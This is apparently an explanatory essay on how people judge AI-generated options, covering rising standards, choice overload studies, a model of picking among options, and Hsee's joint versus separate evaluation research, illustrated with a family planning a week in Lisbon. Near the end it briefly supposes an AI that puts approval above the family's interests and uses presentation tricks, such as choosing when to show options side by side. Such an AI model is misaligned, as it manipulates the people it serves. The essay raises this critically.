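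Chen, Zheng and Zhu think people's standards rose as AI improved. The change seems to have been gradual, because seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next. One cannot tell from the votes whether people noticed more flaws or demanded higher quality. Noticing flaws that were always there is learning, while demanding more because newer models are better is closer to having one's standards changed by the models. Demanding more may also be reasonable, since there is less point in settling for a poor answer when better ones are available.

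Choices between the two answers were steadier. Among 2024 votes that preferred one answer, the share going to the stronger model showed no trend. So the drift affected whether voters thought an answer was good enough much more than which answer they thought was better. After a year of excellent AI itineraries, the family might reject a week in Lisbon that it would once have accepted, but still prefer it to the same alternative.

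Some apparent drift in people's criteria is just inconsistent grading. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would reappear. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings were so unsteady that only a change of more than 4.4 points could confidently be treated as a real change of view. But as a group, the researchers gave criteria such as originality and clarity about the same importance both times. Inconsistency explains less of the drift in the EvalGen study, where participants described the changes aloud as they made them.

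### Showing what the AI could have done differently

A person who sees only one output may not realise that the AI made a choice. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) describe a teacher who asks an AI agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the price against the aquarium's website and buys the tickets, but has to pay a surcharge on arrival because the agent had assumed that all the pupils lived in the state. The price was correct for the request as written. The teacher knew where the pupils lived but didn't know that this affected the price.

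Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that agents finish the task without interrupting the user, then show where they could have chosen differently and what the results would have been. The researchers tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants stated their beliefs on questions such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. They then saw either one or several analyses of the data, which they believed an AI had chosen, and stated their beliefs again. All the analyses were defensible, but their results ranged from negative to positive.

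People who saw a single analysis moved further towards its result than people who saw several. On a scale from 0 (keeping their original belief) to 1 (fully adopting the result they saw), the shift was 0.28 smaller for people who saw several analyses, and they also ended up closer to the middle of the full range of results. People rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis.

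People who saw several analyses took over two minutes longer than those who saw one, and they found it more demanding. Nine analyses had only a slight and uncertain advantage over three, so a short list may be enough. The benefit of seeing several may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the most extreme result for the people who saw only one.

The same display could help the family. An itinerary might come with a note that the AI chose a flat without a lift to save €60, which would remind them of the grandmother. But alternatives also influence people. The participants moved towards the middle of a range that researchers had taken from human experts' analyses. An AI that picks its own alternatives also sets the middle of the range.

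## Jams, chocolates and drone designs: how the number of options affects the choice

An AI can write 24 itineraries for a family's week in Lisbon almost as easily as three, so someone has to decide how many the family will see. A longer list is more likely to contain one they would love, but people may also choose worse from it, be less happy with their choice, or give up without choosing. Psychologists call these effects choice overload.

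The best-known evidence comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), as described in Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd's *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010). Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams in an upscale grocery store, and gave everyone who came up to it a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of those who saw 24 jams bought one, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw 6.

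A larger display may attract curious people who do not want jam. This would explain the whole gap only if ten times as many people had stopped at the larger display as at the smaller one, which is unlikely.

In another study, Iyengar and Lepper offered people a choice from either six or 30 chocolates, so curiosity about a display could not affect who took part. People with 30 options enjoyed choosing more, but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they had picked at 5.5 out of 7, while people with six options rated theirs at 6.3. Everyone could then take their payment as money or as a box of chocolates. Forty-eight per cent of those who had chosen from six took the chocolates, compared with 12 per cent of those who had chosen from 30.

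### Jams in Germany

Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket, with 504 people, and found almost no difference between the small and large displays. Greifeneder repeated the chocolate study with 80 people and found no reliable difference either. Another replication attempt, with jelly beans, also failed.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd then collected every experiment they could find, including unpublished ones. Their meta-analysis statistically combines results from 63 conditions in 50 experiments with 5,036 people. On average, the smaller set had seven options and the larger one 34.

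The studies used different scales, so their results are compared using Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the small-set and large-set groups divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Here a positive number means people did worse with more options, and a negative number means they did better. The original jam study had an effect of 0.77 and the chocolate study 0.88.

The average effect was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Even the upper limit is less than a sixth of the effect in the jam study. Seven conditions counted as zero because their papers reported only that the result was not significant, which may have pulled the average slightly towards zero.

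The effects varied much more than chance would explain, from −1.89 to 1.21. When Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the six highest and six lowest effects, most of the excess variation disappeared and the average was still zero.

Three patterns in the data make the early findings look less reliable. Effects were 0.27 higher in journal articles than in unpublished work, and newer studies found less overload than older ones. The size of the larger set also made no consistent difference, although 60 options should do more harm than 20 if having many options were harmful in itself.

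### When a long menu does harm

An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) combined 99 observations covering 7,202 people and identified four factors that make overload more likely. Once they accounted for these factors, the overall effect of a larger menu was significant.

The first factor is the complexity of the set, or how hard the options are to compare. Options with many attributes are harder to compare, but even a long list is simple if one option is clearly best. The second is the difficulty of the task, which depends on circumstances such as a time limit. The third is uncertainty about one's preferences, which is highest for people who do not know the products or what they like about them. The fourth is the goal of the decision. Someone who is only browsing can enjoy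 a long list, but someone who has to pick one option and wants to save effort will find it a burden.

Scheibehenne and colleagues list the effect sizes of individual experiments, and some of these illustrate how much each factor can matter.

| Factor | Options | Less overload | More overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the set | 6 or 30 pencils | One attribute each: −0.12 | Six attributes each: 0.81 |
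| Difficulty of the task | 6 or 30 chocolates | No time pressure: 0.08 | Time pressure: 1.21 |
| Uncertainty about preferences | 4 or 16 chocolates | An ideal chocolate in mind: −0.36 | No ideal in mind: 0.72 |
| Goal of the decision | 10 or 50 kinds of jelly beans | Decide whether to buy, then pick: −0.67 | Pick, then decide whether to buy: 0.22 |

The jelly bean result has a plausible explanation. People who first decide whether to buy anything look at the assortment as a whole, and a bigger assortment looks more attractive. People who pick first have to compare similar options, and none stands out.

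These experiments were small, with only 21 people in each of the two time-pressure conditions, so the true effect behind the 1.21 could be anywhere from about 0.3 to more than 2. The evidence on goals also differs from the rest, because nearly all of those experiments asked people whether they would rather choose from a small or a large assortment, according to *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021). Their answers show which size people prefer, but people may do better with the other size.

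Scheibehenne and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload* (2011). They removed every condition in which people had clear preferences, expertise or too little time, and the average effect size across the remaining 56 conditions was 0.04. They also pointed out that although people who know what they like do better with more options, it does not follow that people who don't know do worse. In 58 of the original 63 conditions people had no strong preferences, and overload did not reliably appear.

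The reply is convincing on that point, but it doesn't rule out overload when several factors coincide. An average also depends on which situations researchers tested, and most studies tested sweets and other small purchases. The family's choice is harder because an itinerary has dozens of attributes, they don't know Lisbon, and they have to pick one week.

In the meta-analysis, having clear preferences or expertise lowered the effect by 0.50, enough to make an average long menu an advantage. Writing down what they want before they look at the options may therefore reduce the family's uncertainty and help them choose from a long list, even if the AI never sees the note.

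### A best number that moves

If people like having some choice but not too much, their satisfaction should rise with the number of options and then fall. Zhang and Xu looked for such a peak in the 99 effects that Chernev and colleagues used, leaving out studies in which people chose between assortments. Almost every experiment compared only two menu sizes, which is too few to show a peak within a single study.

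The method uses differences between studies' results. Suppose that Anna is happiest with 8 options and Ben with 20. Both prefer 4 options to 2, and 40 to 60, but Anna prefers 8 to 20 and Ben prefers 20 to 8. So if the best number differs between people or situations, results should vary most among studies whose menu sizes are near those best numbers. If everyone had the same best number and differed only in how strongly they felt about it, the effects in studies near that number should all be close to zero, so they would vary little.

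Zhang and Xu sorted the studies by the midpoint between the two menu sizes each study compared. The standard deviation of the effects was 0.25 for midpoints around 5, rose to 0.96 at 10 and 1.74 at 12, and fell to 0.48 at 19. They expected this pattern if the peak exists and its position varies.

One weakness of this argument is that some researchers designed their experiments to show the effect reversing. For example, the chocolate experiment in the table above compared 4 options with 16, a midpoint of 10, and found effects of −0.36 in one group and 0.72 in the other. If such experiments tend to use medium-sized menus, their results will disagree at those sizes whether or not there is a peak. And even if Zhang and Xu are right, 10 to 12 is where the studies disagree most, which doesn't make that the best number of options to offer.

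They also reanalysed a direct test, in which 611 people chose from a web page showing 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolates. Satisfaction was highest somewhere between 24 and 50, which suggests that the best number of chocolates for a web page is not six, although the original researchers' tests could not distinguish the differences from chance.

A much larger experiment found a much lower number. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes a study by Long, Sun and colleagues (2024) on the shopping sites of the Chinese company Alibaba. When someone asked a seller about a product but had not bought it five minutes later, the site sent a message recommending that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. More than 1.6 million people viewed these messages over two months in 2020.

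Messages recommending two products worked best. People who saw three or four were less likely to click or buy, especially when the products were expensive. About two-thirds of the drop in purchases came from people who never started looking at the recommendations. This makes the result less relevant to the family, because Alibaba's shoppers could ignore a message they had not asked for, whereas someone who asks an AI for itineraries has already decided to look.

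### Buying, enjoying and choosing well

Although these experiments are described by the same name, the jam and Alibaba studies measured whether people chose at all, while the chocolate study measured how much people liked what they had chosen. None of these studies measured whether people had picked the best option available.

Chernev and colleagues found that four measures gave similar results: satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and willingness to switch to another option later. They conclude that researchers can use these interchangeably. But all four concern how people feel about a choice or whether they commit to it. A person can be pleased with a poor choice, especially if they never find out what the alternatives would have been like.

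Scheibehenne and colleagues distinguish satisfaction with the chosen item, with the process of deciding and with the experience as a whole, and suspect that participants confuse the three when they answer. Not choosing is also ambiguous, because someone who leaves without jam may have felt overwhelmed or may have sensibly decided to keep their money. They may also have concluded from a large display that good jam is easy to find and that there is no hurry to buy it.

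One of Iyengar and Lepper's studies came closer to measuring the quality of people's choices. People wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from, but they may have put in less effort rather than picked worse topics.

Ignoring quality is reasonable for jam, because the shopper's enjoyment is what matters, but quality is often the main concern with an AI's proposals. For example, the family could be delighted with an itinerary in March and discover in May that the tram it relies on doesn't run.

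### The best-looking of *n* options

A simple model shows how the number of options affects the quality of the pick. Each option has a true quality, and the chooser forms a judgement of it. Both are in standard deviations from their averages, so 0 is an average option and 1 is a good one. Let *r* be the correlation between judgement and true quality, where 1 means the chooser is always right and 0 means the judgements are worthless.

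If both quantities follow a normal distribution, an option that the chooser rates at *j* has an expected true quality of *r* × *j*. With *r* = 0.5, for example, an option that looks two standard deviations above average is on average only one above. The chooser picks the option with the highest rating. Write *m*(*n*) for the average value of the highest of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Then

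expected true quality of the pick = *r* × *m*(*n*)

Each extra option raises *m*(*n*), but by less than the one before. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.27 for six and 1.95 for 24. So if people judge just as accurately however long the list is, a longer list gives a better pick on average. With *r* = 0.8, the expected quality rises from 1.01 with six options to 1.56 with 24.

But people given 24 options may skim them. If *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected quality with 24 options is 0.5 × 1.95, or about 0.97, slightly below the 1.01 they would get from judging six options carefully. The table gives the accuracy at which a longer list is only as good as six options judged with *r* = 0.8.

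| Number of options | *m*(*n*) | Accuracy needed to match six options |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.62 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.40 |

A longer list does harm only if accuracy falls a long way, which may be one reason the average effect in the experiments is so small. Accuracy can fall that far when options are complex or time is short, which are two of the four factors.

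The same model could explain why people might be less satisfied with a longer list even if they choose equally well from it. With six options and *r* = 0.8, the option someone picks looks 1.27 standard deviations above average and is actually 1.01 above. With 24 options and *r* = 0.5, the pick looks 1.95 above average and is actually 0.97 above. The two picks are about equally good, but the second is almost a full standard deviation worse than it looked, so people who take their own ratings at face value will be much more disappointed by it. This fits an explanation mentioned by Scheibehenne and colleagues, that large assortments raise expectations which the chosen option then fails to meet.

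So far the model has left out the effort of looking. Suppose that one standard deviation in the quality of a week in Lisbon is worth €100 to the family, and that inspecting an itinerary costs €7.50 of their time, as before. With *r* = 0.8, going from one itinerary to two is worth €45. The sixth adds about €8.30 and the seventh only €6.80, so they should stop at six. With *r* = 0.5, each itinerary adds less, and they should stop at four. The net benefit rises and then falls as itineraries are added, and the peak depends on the person's accuracy and the value of their time. Zhang and Xu inferred the same shape, and it appears even if nobody feels overwhelmed.

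The model assumes that the chooser always chooses something and takes the option that looks best. It also assumes that the options are independent draws from the same normal distribution and that the chooser judges each with the same accuracy. In practice, showing options side by side can change how people judge them, and shortening a list of insurance plans may help or hurt depending on which plans are removed.

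Options that one AI writes from one prompt are probably not independent, because they are likely to resemble one another. If the true qualities of the itineraries have a correlation of 0.75, and the family can still tell them apart as accurately as before, the gain from choosing is only half as large. Asking for 24 variations on the same week would then mostly waste the family's time.

The model also assumes that mistakes are random. If an AI makes bad options look good, *r* falls regardless of the list's length. It can even become negative, which means that better-looking options tend to be worse. A longer list then makes the expected pick worse, because the chooser has more chances to find an option that is both attractive and bad.

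### Drones that look wrong

Something like this may have happened in an experiment that measured how well people chose among AI-generated drone designs. For *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) recruited 156 students at a US university, of whom 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and the rest came from an engineering design course. Each student worked on three problems, such as choosing a drone to monitor wildfires. One problem offered 2 designs, one offered 8 and one offered 16.

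The students chose from each set three times. They saw a table and chart of performance data, a 3D picture, or both. The best design scored highest in a flight simulator, on a formula that weighted hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost equally. The table shows how often students chose it.

| What the students saw | 2 designs | 8 designs | 16 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 97% | 48% | 41% |
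| Data and picture | 64% | 30% | 24% |
| Picture only | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% | 6% |

The figures do not establish Xu and colleagues' suggestion that large numbers of options overwhelmed the students. Anyone's chance of finding the single best option falls as the list grows, as the last row shows, even though a design picked at random from 16 is no worse on average than one picked at random from two. When the number of designs doubled from 8 to 16, the students' success rate with data fell only from 48 to 41 per cent, while a random guesser's would have halved.

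The problems also differed in more than the number of options. In the set of two, the better drone hovered for 429 seconds compared with 212, lifted 50 kilograms compared with 27, and cost almost $190 less, so the choice was obvious from the table. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set out to test the effect of the number of options.

In the set of 16, it was much less obvious which design was best. The winner cost $1,584 and hovered for 238 seconds. The second most popular choice among students who saw only data cost $646 and hovered for 210 seconds. It could lift much less, but the formula arguably overcounted lift, because two of its four equally weighted criteria, maximum lift and effective lift (maximum lift minus the drone's own weight), measured nearly the same thing. A student who chose the cheaper drone may therefore have chosen sensibly and still been counted as wrong.

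The effect of the pictures is more striking because the designs were the same each time. Adding a picture to the data lowered the students' success on all three problems, and with pictures alone they did far worse than random guessing. They preferred symmetrical drones with all the propellers on one level, and the winning designs did not look like that. When there were two options, students chose the better drone 155 times from the data alone, but 55 of those choices switched to the more conventional drone when the picture was added.

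If the simulator was right, the pictures gave the students a misleading reason to reject good designs. But the students had been told that the AI's designs might not work in real life and asked to use their engineering knowledge. One student thought that a design with excellent statistics would not fly well, and others worried about repairs and manufacturing, which the data did not cover. The experiment does not show whether the students were prejudiced against odd-looking drones or knew something the simulator left out.

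Xu and colleagues recommend showing people fewer designs at once and letting them study the data before they see a picture. Their results support the second recommendation better than the first. The family could likewise compare walking distances and prices before opening the photographs.

### How many options an AI should show

People who ask an AI for options can also shorten the list by describing what they want more precisely. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, offer a mathematical model of this trade-off. The user sends the AI a description of their taste, which may be vague. The AI replies with *n* items, and the user picks the one they like best. The user's payoff is

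match of the chosen item − *a* × log *n* − *b* × *I*

The match is 1 for a perfect item and 0 for one unrelated to the user's taste. *I* is the amount of information in the description, meaning how much it narrows down the AI's beliefs. The numbers *a* and *b* set the penalties for searching through the list and for describing.

In the basic version, the AI draws items at random, choosing each with the probability that it is the user's favourite. The best policy then depends on how much effort it takes to describe what the user wants and to examine the options. If describing is easy, the user should write a precise description and receive a single answer. Dong and colleagues give the example of a long research report, which takes so much effort to read that nobody wants several versions. If describing is very hard, perhaps because the user doesn't know what they want, they should say nothing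 and browse a long list, as window-shoppers do. In between, the user should describe the main points and choose from a list that covers the rest.

The list must grow quickly with the number of features the user cares about, because each feature left out of the description multiplies the combinations the list must cover. For 15 features, Dong and colleagues suggest showing 15 items at plausible costs. But their printed growth rate of 0.15 per feature gives e^(0.15 × 15), which is between nine and ten items.

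An AI can do better by giving more weight to the description than to its own uncertainty. Suppose an item that fits the description exactly has a match of 0.8 with the user's true taste. In the model, when there are many features, a single item drawn at random has an expected match of only 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, because the randomness adds a second error to the user's own. The AI should therefore show exactly what the user described if it can show only one item, and spread the items out around the description if it can show several.

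When the AI chooses this spread as well as possible, the expected match of the best item is approximately

√(1 − (1 − *ρ*²) × *n*^(−2/*d*))

Here *ρ* is the match between the description and the user's taste, and *d* is the number of features. With 15 features and a description that matches at 0.8, showing 15 items instead of one raises the expected match from 0.80 to about 0.87. Showing 15 items without a description gives only 0.55.

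In the formula, a better description and a longer list both shrink the same product, so one can replace the other. With many features, the best policy is to rely entirely on whichever takes less effort per unit of information, rather than describing a little and browsing a little. That mix can be best in the basic version only because the AI makes poor use of the description.

This conclusion depends on how effort is measured in the model. Search effort grows with the logarithm of *n*, so going from 12 items to 24 adds no more effort than going from one to two. That may be reasonable for pictures of sweaters, which people can dismiss at a glance. But if the family spends 15 minutes on each itinerary, going from 12 to 24 would take three more hours, while going from one to two would take only 15 more minutes, so they would need a shorter list than the model's optimum.

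The model also assumes that the user always recognises the best item on the list (*r* = 1). None of the students' results with the drones came close to that once there were eight designs to choose from. When people make mistakes, each extra option is worth less to them but takes just as long to inspect, so they should put more of their effort into the description if they know what to write.

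## Two dictionaries: judging one option alone or two side by side

A second itinerary gives the Lisbon family another chance of a good week, but it also changes how they judge the first one. Psychologists call it separate evaluation when people judge one option alone, and joint evaluation when they judge two or more side by side. The two methods can produce opposite preferences, even when people answer the same question about the same options.

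In the best-known example, from *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but was otherwise like new. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each. Others saw only one and believed that the shop had no other.

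| Average price offered | A: 10,000 entries, like new | B: 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| By students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| By students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap between the students who saw only A and those who saw only B could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the $8 gap in the other direction and the reversal as a whole are very unlikely to be.

In a similar experiment, 112 students set salaries for one or both of two programmers who would work in a language called KY. One had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced programmer $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700, a gap very unlikely to be chance. Students who saw both offered $33,200 and $31,200, respectively. This time the gap in joint evaluation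 was the one that could have been chance, but the reversal was again clear.

### Why an entry count needs a reference

Someone who sees only dictionary A does not know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, and someone who sees only dictionary B has the same difficulty with 20,000. Both are likely to treat the number as roughly average, so it raises both prices by about the same amount. But everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, so the cover decides which dictionary gets the higher price. When students see both dictionaries, they notice that B has twice as many entries but learn little new about the cover.

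If the tear lowers the price by the same amount in both conditions, and the number of entries doesn't affect what people offer when they see only one dictionary, then the tear lowers the price by $4. Students who saw both dictionaries offered $8 more for B despite the tear, so the extra 10,000 entries were worth about $12 to them.

Hsee calls an attribute easy to evaluate if people can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. People can understand an attribute and still find it hard to evaluate. A traveller knows what $50 is, but may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country.

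In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues measured how much reference information helps. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on one score on an exam the students had never heard of.

| What the students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
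| Higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who had no reference rated the best possible score less than one point higher than the worst. Students who knew the average could tell good scores from bad ones, but they rated 1,300 and 1,400 about the same. Only students who knew the range reliably distinguished all four scores.

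If a missing reference causes the reversal, supplying one should remove it. Hsee tested this by asking 202 students to price CD players. One player held five discs and had 0.003 per cent distortion. The other held 20 discs but had 0.01 per cent distortion, so it sounded worse. Students who saw one player, and knew only that less distortion is better, offered $212 for the better-sounding player and $256 for the larger one. Those who saw both offered $228 for the better-sounding player and $204 for the larger one. Other students were also told that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. With this information, students offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw one player ($222 versus $177) or both ($222 versus $186).

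This suggests a simple way to help the family. An itinerary with nine kilometres of walking a day is hard to judge on its own, but a note that most plans involve between three and ten would let them see that nine is near the top of the range. They could read the note in seconds, whereas inspecting a second itinerary takes 15 minutes.

But explaining only some of the numbers can cause a reversal. Hsee showed 98 students one or both of two televisions. One was rated 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other was rated 40 for clarity and 18 for warranty. There was no reversal while both ratings were unexplained. When Hsee then told the students that the warranty rating was its length in months, those who saw both televisions still offered more for the clearer picture, but those who saw only one now tended to offer more for the longer warranty.

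### More ice cream for less money

A torn cover is a real fault, so a student who preferred the neater dictionary was not necessarily wrong. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) therefore used pairs in which one option was simply better. In one study, 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One seller put eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup, and another piled seven ounces into a five-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving offered, on average, $1.66 for the eight ounces and $2.26 for the seven. Those who saw both offered $1.85 for the eight ounces and $1.56 for the seven.

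In another study, 104 students priced sets of dinnerware. The small set had 24 intact pieces. The large one had the same 24 plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces. Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the small one and $23.25 for the large one. Those who saw both offered $29.70 for the small one and $32.03 for the large one.

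The people who saw one option did not know about the other, so none of them knowingly chose less. They had to judge the ice cream against its cup and the intact pieces against the broken ones. Hsee expects people in the ice cream trade to avoid this mistake because they know what seven ounces is worth.

Giving people a range helps them compare options only if the range is the same for all of them. In a third study, 83 students rated how generous a friend's gift was, from 0 to 6. Some read about a $55 coat from a shop whose coats cost between $50 and $500, and others read about a $45 scarf from a shop whose scarves cost between $5 and $50. The scarf scored 5.63 and the coat 5.00. Knowing the range misled the students because each gift had a different one. Similarly, an AI that described one hotel as cheap for its luxury district and another as expensive for its modest district could lead the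 family to favour the hotel with the higher price.

Adding a small loss to a gamble can make it more attractive, because the prize looks large beside the loss. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes a gamble with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9, which people rated at 9.4 out of 20 for attractiveness. When the other 29 chances meant losing five cents instead of nothing, the rating rose to 14.9. In another test, 96 students chose between a gamble and a certain $2. The gamble was chosen by 33 per cent when it had no loss and by 61 per cent when it had the five-cent loss. These students compared two options and were still swayed, so comparison does not remove every error of this kind, and to avoid this one they would have needed to see the two gambles together.

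### The replication with 403 people

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the scarf, ice cream and dinnerware studies with 403 people. They preregistered the work, recording their plans before collecting data. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, as in the research on choice overload. For people who saw both options, the standard deviation is that of the differences between each person's two prices.

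| Study | Expected result | Original effect | New effect (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf or coat, one seen | Less is better | 0.70 | 0.99 (0.72 to 1.26) |
| Ice cream, one seen | Less is better | 0.74 | 0.32 (0.07 to 0.56) |
| Dinnerware, one seen | Less is better | 0.97 | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.02) |
| Ice cream, both seen | More is better | 0.92 | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) |
| Dinnerware, both seen | More is better | 0.37 | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) |

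The surprising part of Hsee's finding held up in all three studies. The seemingly obvious part, that people who see both options will pay more for the one that offers more, was much weaker and may not exist for dinnerware. A SIPS conference talk on the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), raised the possibility that Hsee's explanation is wrong.

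The dinnerware result gives some reason to think so. If people undervalued the large set only because they could not tell whether 31 pieces was a lot, seeing the small set should have corrected them. Perhaps the broken pieces put them off for other reasons. The extra intact pieces were six cups and a single saucer, and a buyer could reasonably decide that these were not worth paying for if it meant having to throw away nine broken pieces.

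But seeing both sets removed the strong preference for the small one, so it still mattered a great deal whether people judged the sets alone or side by side. The CD players are also better evidence for Hsee's explanation than the dinnerware, because a sentence about the range eliminated the reversal without any change to the players. Vonasch and colleagues did not repeat the CD player experiment.

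### Attributes with a natural scale

Hsee and Jiao Zhang later extended the idea in *General Evaluability Theory* (2010), which aims to predict when people react differently to different values of an attribute they care about. In the theory, this depends on whether people judge options jointly or separately, what they know, and whether the attribute has a natural scale. Temperature has one, because people can feel that a room is cold without visiting a warmer one. Most people need either knowledge or a second diamond to judge a diamond's size, because size has no natural scale for them.

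For the family, heat and noise have a natural scale, while prices and floor areas do not. Stairs have one too, since the grandmother can feel in her knees when there are too many. But an itinerary gives only a number, and she may not know how 60 steps will feel. Even an attribute that people judge easily in life can be hard to evaluate in a written proposal. An AI could help by comparing the number with something she knows, for example by saying that 60 steps is twice as many as at her own house.

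Hsee and colleagues also treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. Someone who views houses one at a time remembers the earlier ones, so only the first viewing is fully separate. Likewise, a person who has read fifty AI-generated itineraries has a rough sense of how they vary and can compare the next one against it, even if it is shown alone.

### Differences that nobody notices later

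Comparison can also mislead. Suppose the family is choosing between hotel rooms of 18 and 22 square metres. Side by side, the larger room looks clearly better, and they might pay €100 more for it. But they will spend the week in only one room, and may never notice the four square metres. Hsee and Zhang proposed in 2004 that people who compare options overestimate how much a difference in amount will affect their happiness, and called this distinction bias. They did not expect the same error when options differ in kind, such as a room with a window and one without.

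*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the 2004 experiments with 824 people. In one, people imagined how happy they would be if they sold a certain number of books. Those who compared 80 books with 160, or 160 with 240, predicted a larger difference in happiness than was found between groups who each considered only one number. They did not exaggerate the difference between selling no books and selling 80, which is a difference in kind. These results matched the original findings.

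The other experiment was about copying and pasting 10 or 25 words, which were either positive or negative. People who compared these tasks did not consistently exaggerate the difference, so the replication gives distinction bias only mixed support. The book-sales experiment did support the bias, but the sales were hypothetical. It therefore shows that people predict differently when they compare, but not which predictions would match how they would feel after selling the books.

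Distinction bias is a mistake only when the person's experience is what counts. If one medicine carries a slightly lower risk of a stroke than another, no patient will feel the difference, but the lower risk is still a good reason to choose it. Similarly, the family will probably not notice whether a train connection leaves them 20 minutes to spare or 12, but the extra eight minutes make them less likely to miss the train.

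### Which judgement to trust

Hsee recommends joint evaluation for finding out which option is objectively better, but suggests that separate evaluation may better predict people's later experience. In Hsee's example, a novelist has written two versions of a book and asks a critic which to publish. The critic reads both, but future readers will read only one, so even a critic who shares their taste may recommend the version those readers would enjoy less.

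This works when there is a clear standard, such as ounces of ice cream or readers' enjoyment, but many choices have none. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people compared the two, 75 per cent found the $600 settlement more acceptable, but when people rated one settlement at a time, 71 per cent rated the equal split higher. Neither group was clearly mistaken, because people can reasonably care about both the extra $100 and being treated equally.

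In another of their examples, people voted for a politician who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction over one who would create 1,000 and had a clean record. When they rated the candidates separately, they favoured the one with the clean record. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that findings like these do not settle whether either way of judging is reliable. A reversal shows that the two judgements conflict, but deciding between them requires some other argument.

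According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people who judge options side by side take more time and rely more on quantities and less on feelings. Attributes that people can judge only by comparison are almost always quantities, while those they can judge without one are often qualities. The extra thought will help if the quantities are what matter. But a family that spends an hour comparing prices and distances may give less weight to its sense that one of the weeks sounds dull.

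Whoever presents the options can exploit this by choosing whether to show them alone or side by side. Hsee advises sellers to seek a direct comparison if their product is better on attributes that are hard to evaluate, and to avoid one if it is better only on attributes that are easy to evaluate. An AI that prioritized approval over giving the family a good week could follow the same advice.

### One AI answer to approve, or two to rank

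A person asked to approve a single AI proposal is doing separate evaluation, while a person asked which of two answers is better is doing joint evaluation. Separate evaluation is risky because a reader can see at once that an answer is fluent and well organised, but may find it hard to tell how complete it is. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines evaluability bias as the tendency to give an attribute weight because it is easy to evaluate rather than because it is important. The family shows this bias if they approve a neatly formatted itinerary without asking how far they would have to walk.

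A second answer can reveal omissions that people tend to miss when they review only one. If one itinerary mentions that its hotel has a lift, the family will notice that the other doesn't mention one. This doesn't work if both answers leave out the same thing, which may often happen when they come from the same AI.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study of AI answers, fits this pattern. It collected both ratings, which score one answer from 1 to 7, and rankings, which say which of two answers is better. The ratings implied a different preference from the rankings about 60 per cent of the time, whether the judges were people or a language model. People gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy when they compared two. Density is easy to see in a single answer, while an error may become apparent only when another answer contradicts it.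 Ties probably account for some of the disagreement, since a judge can give two answers the same score and still slightly prefer one. The answers came from much weaker models than today's, so the 60 per cent is better treated as a historical figure than a current estimate.

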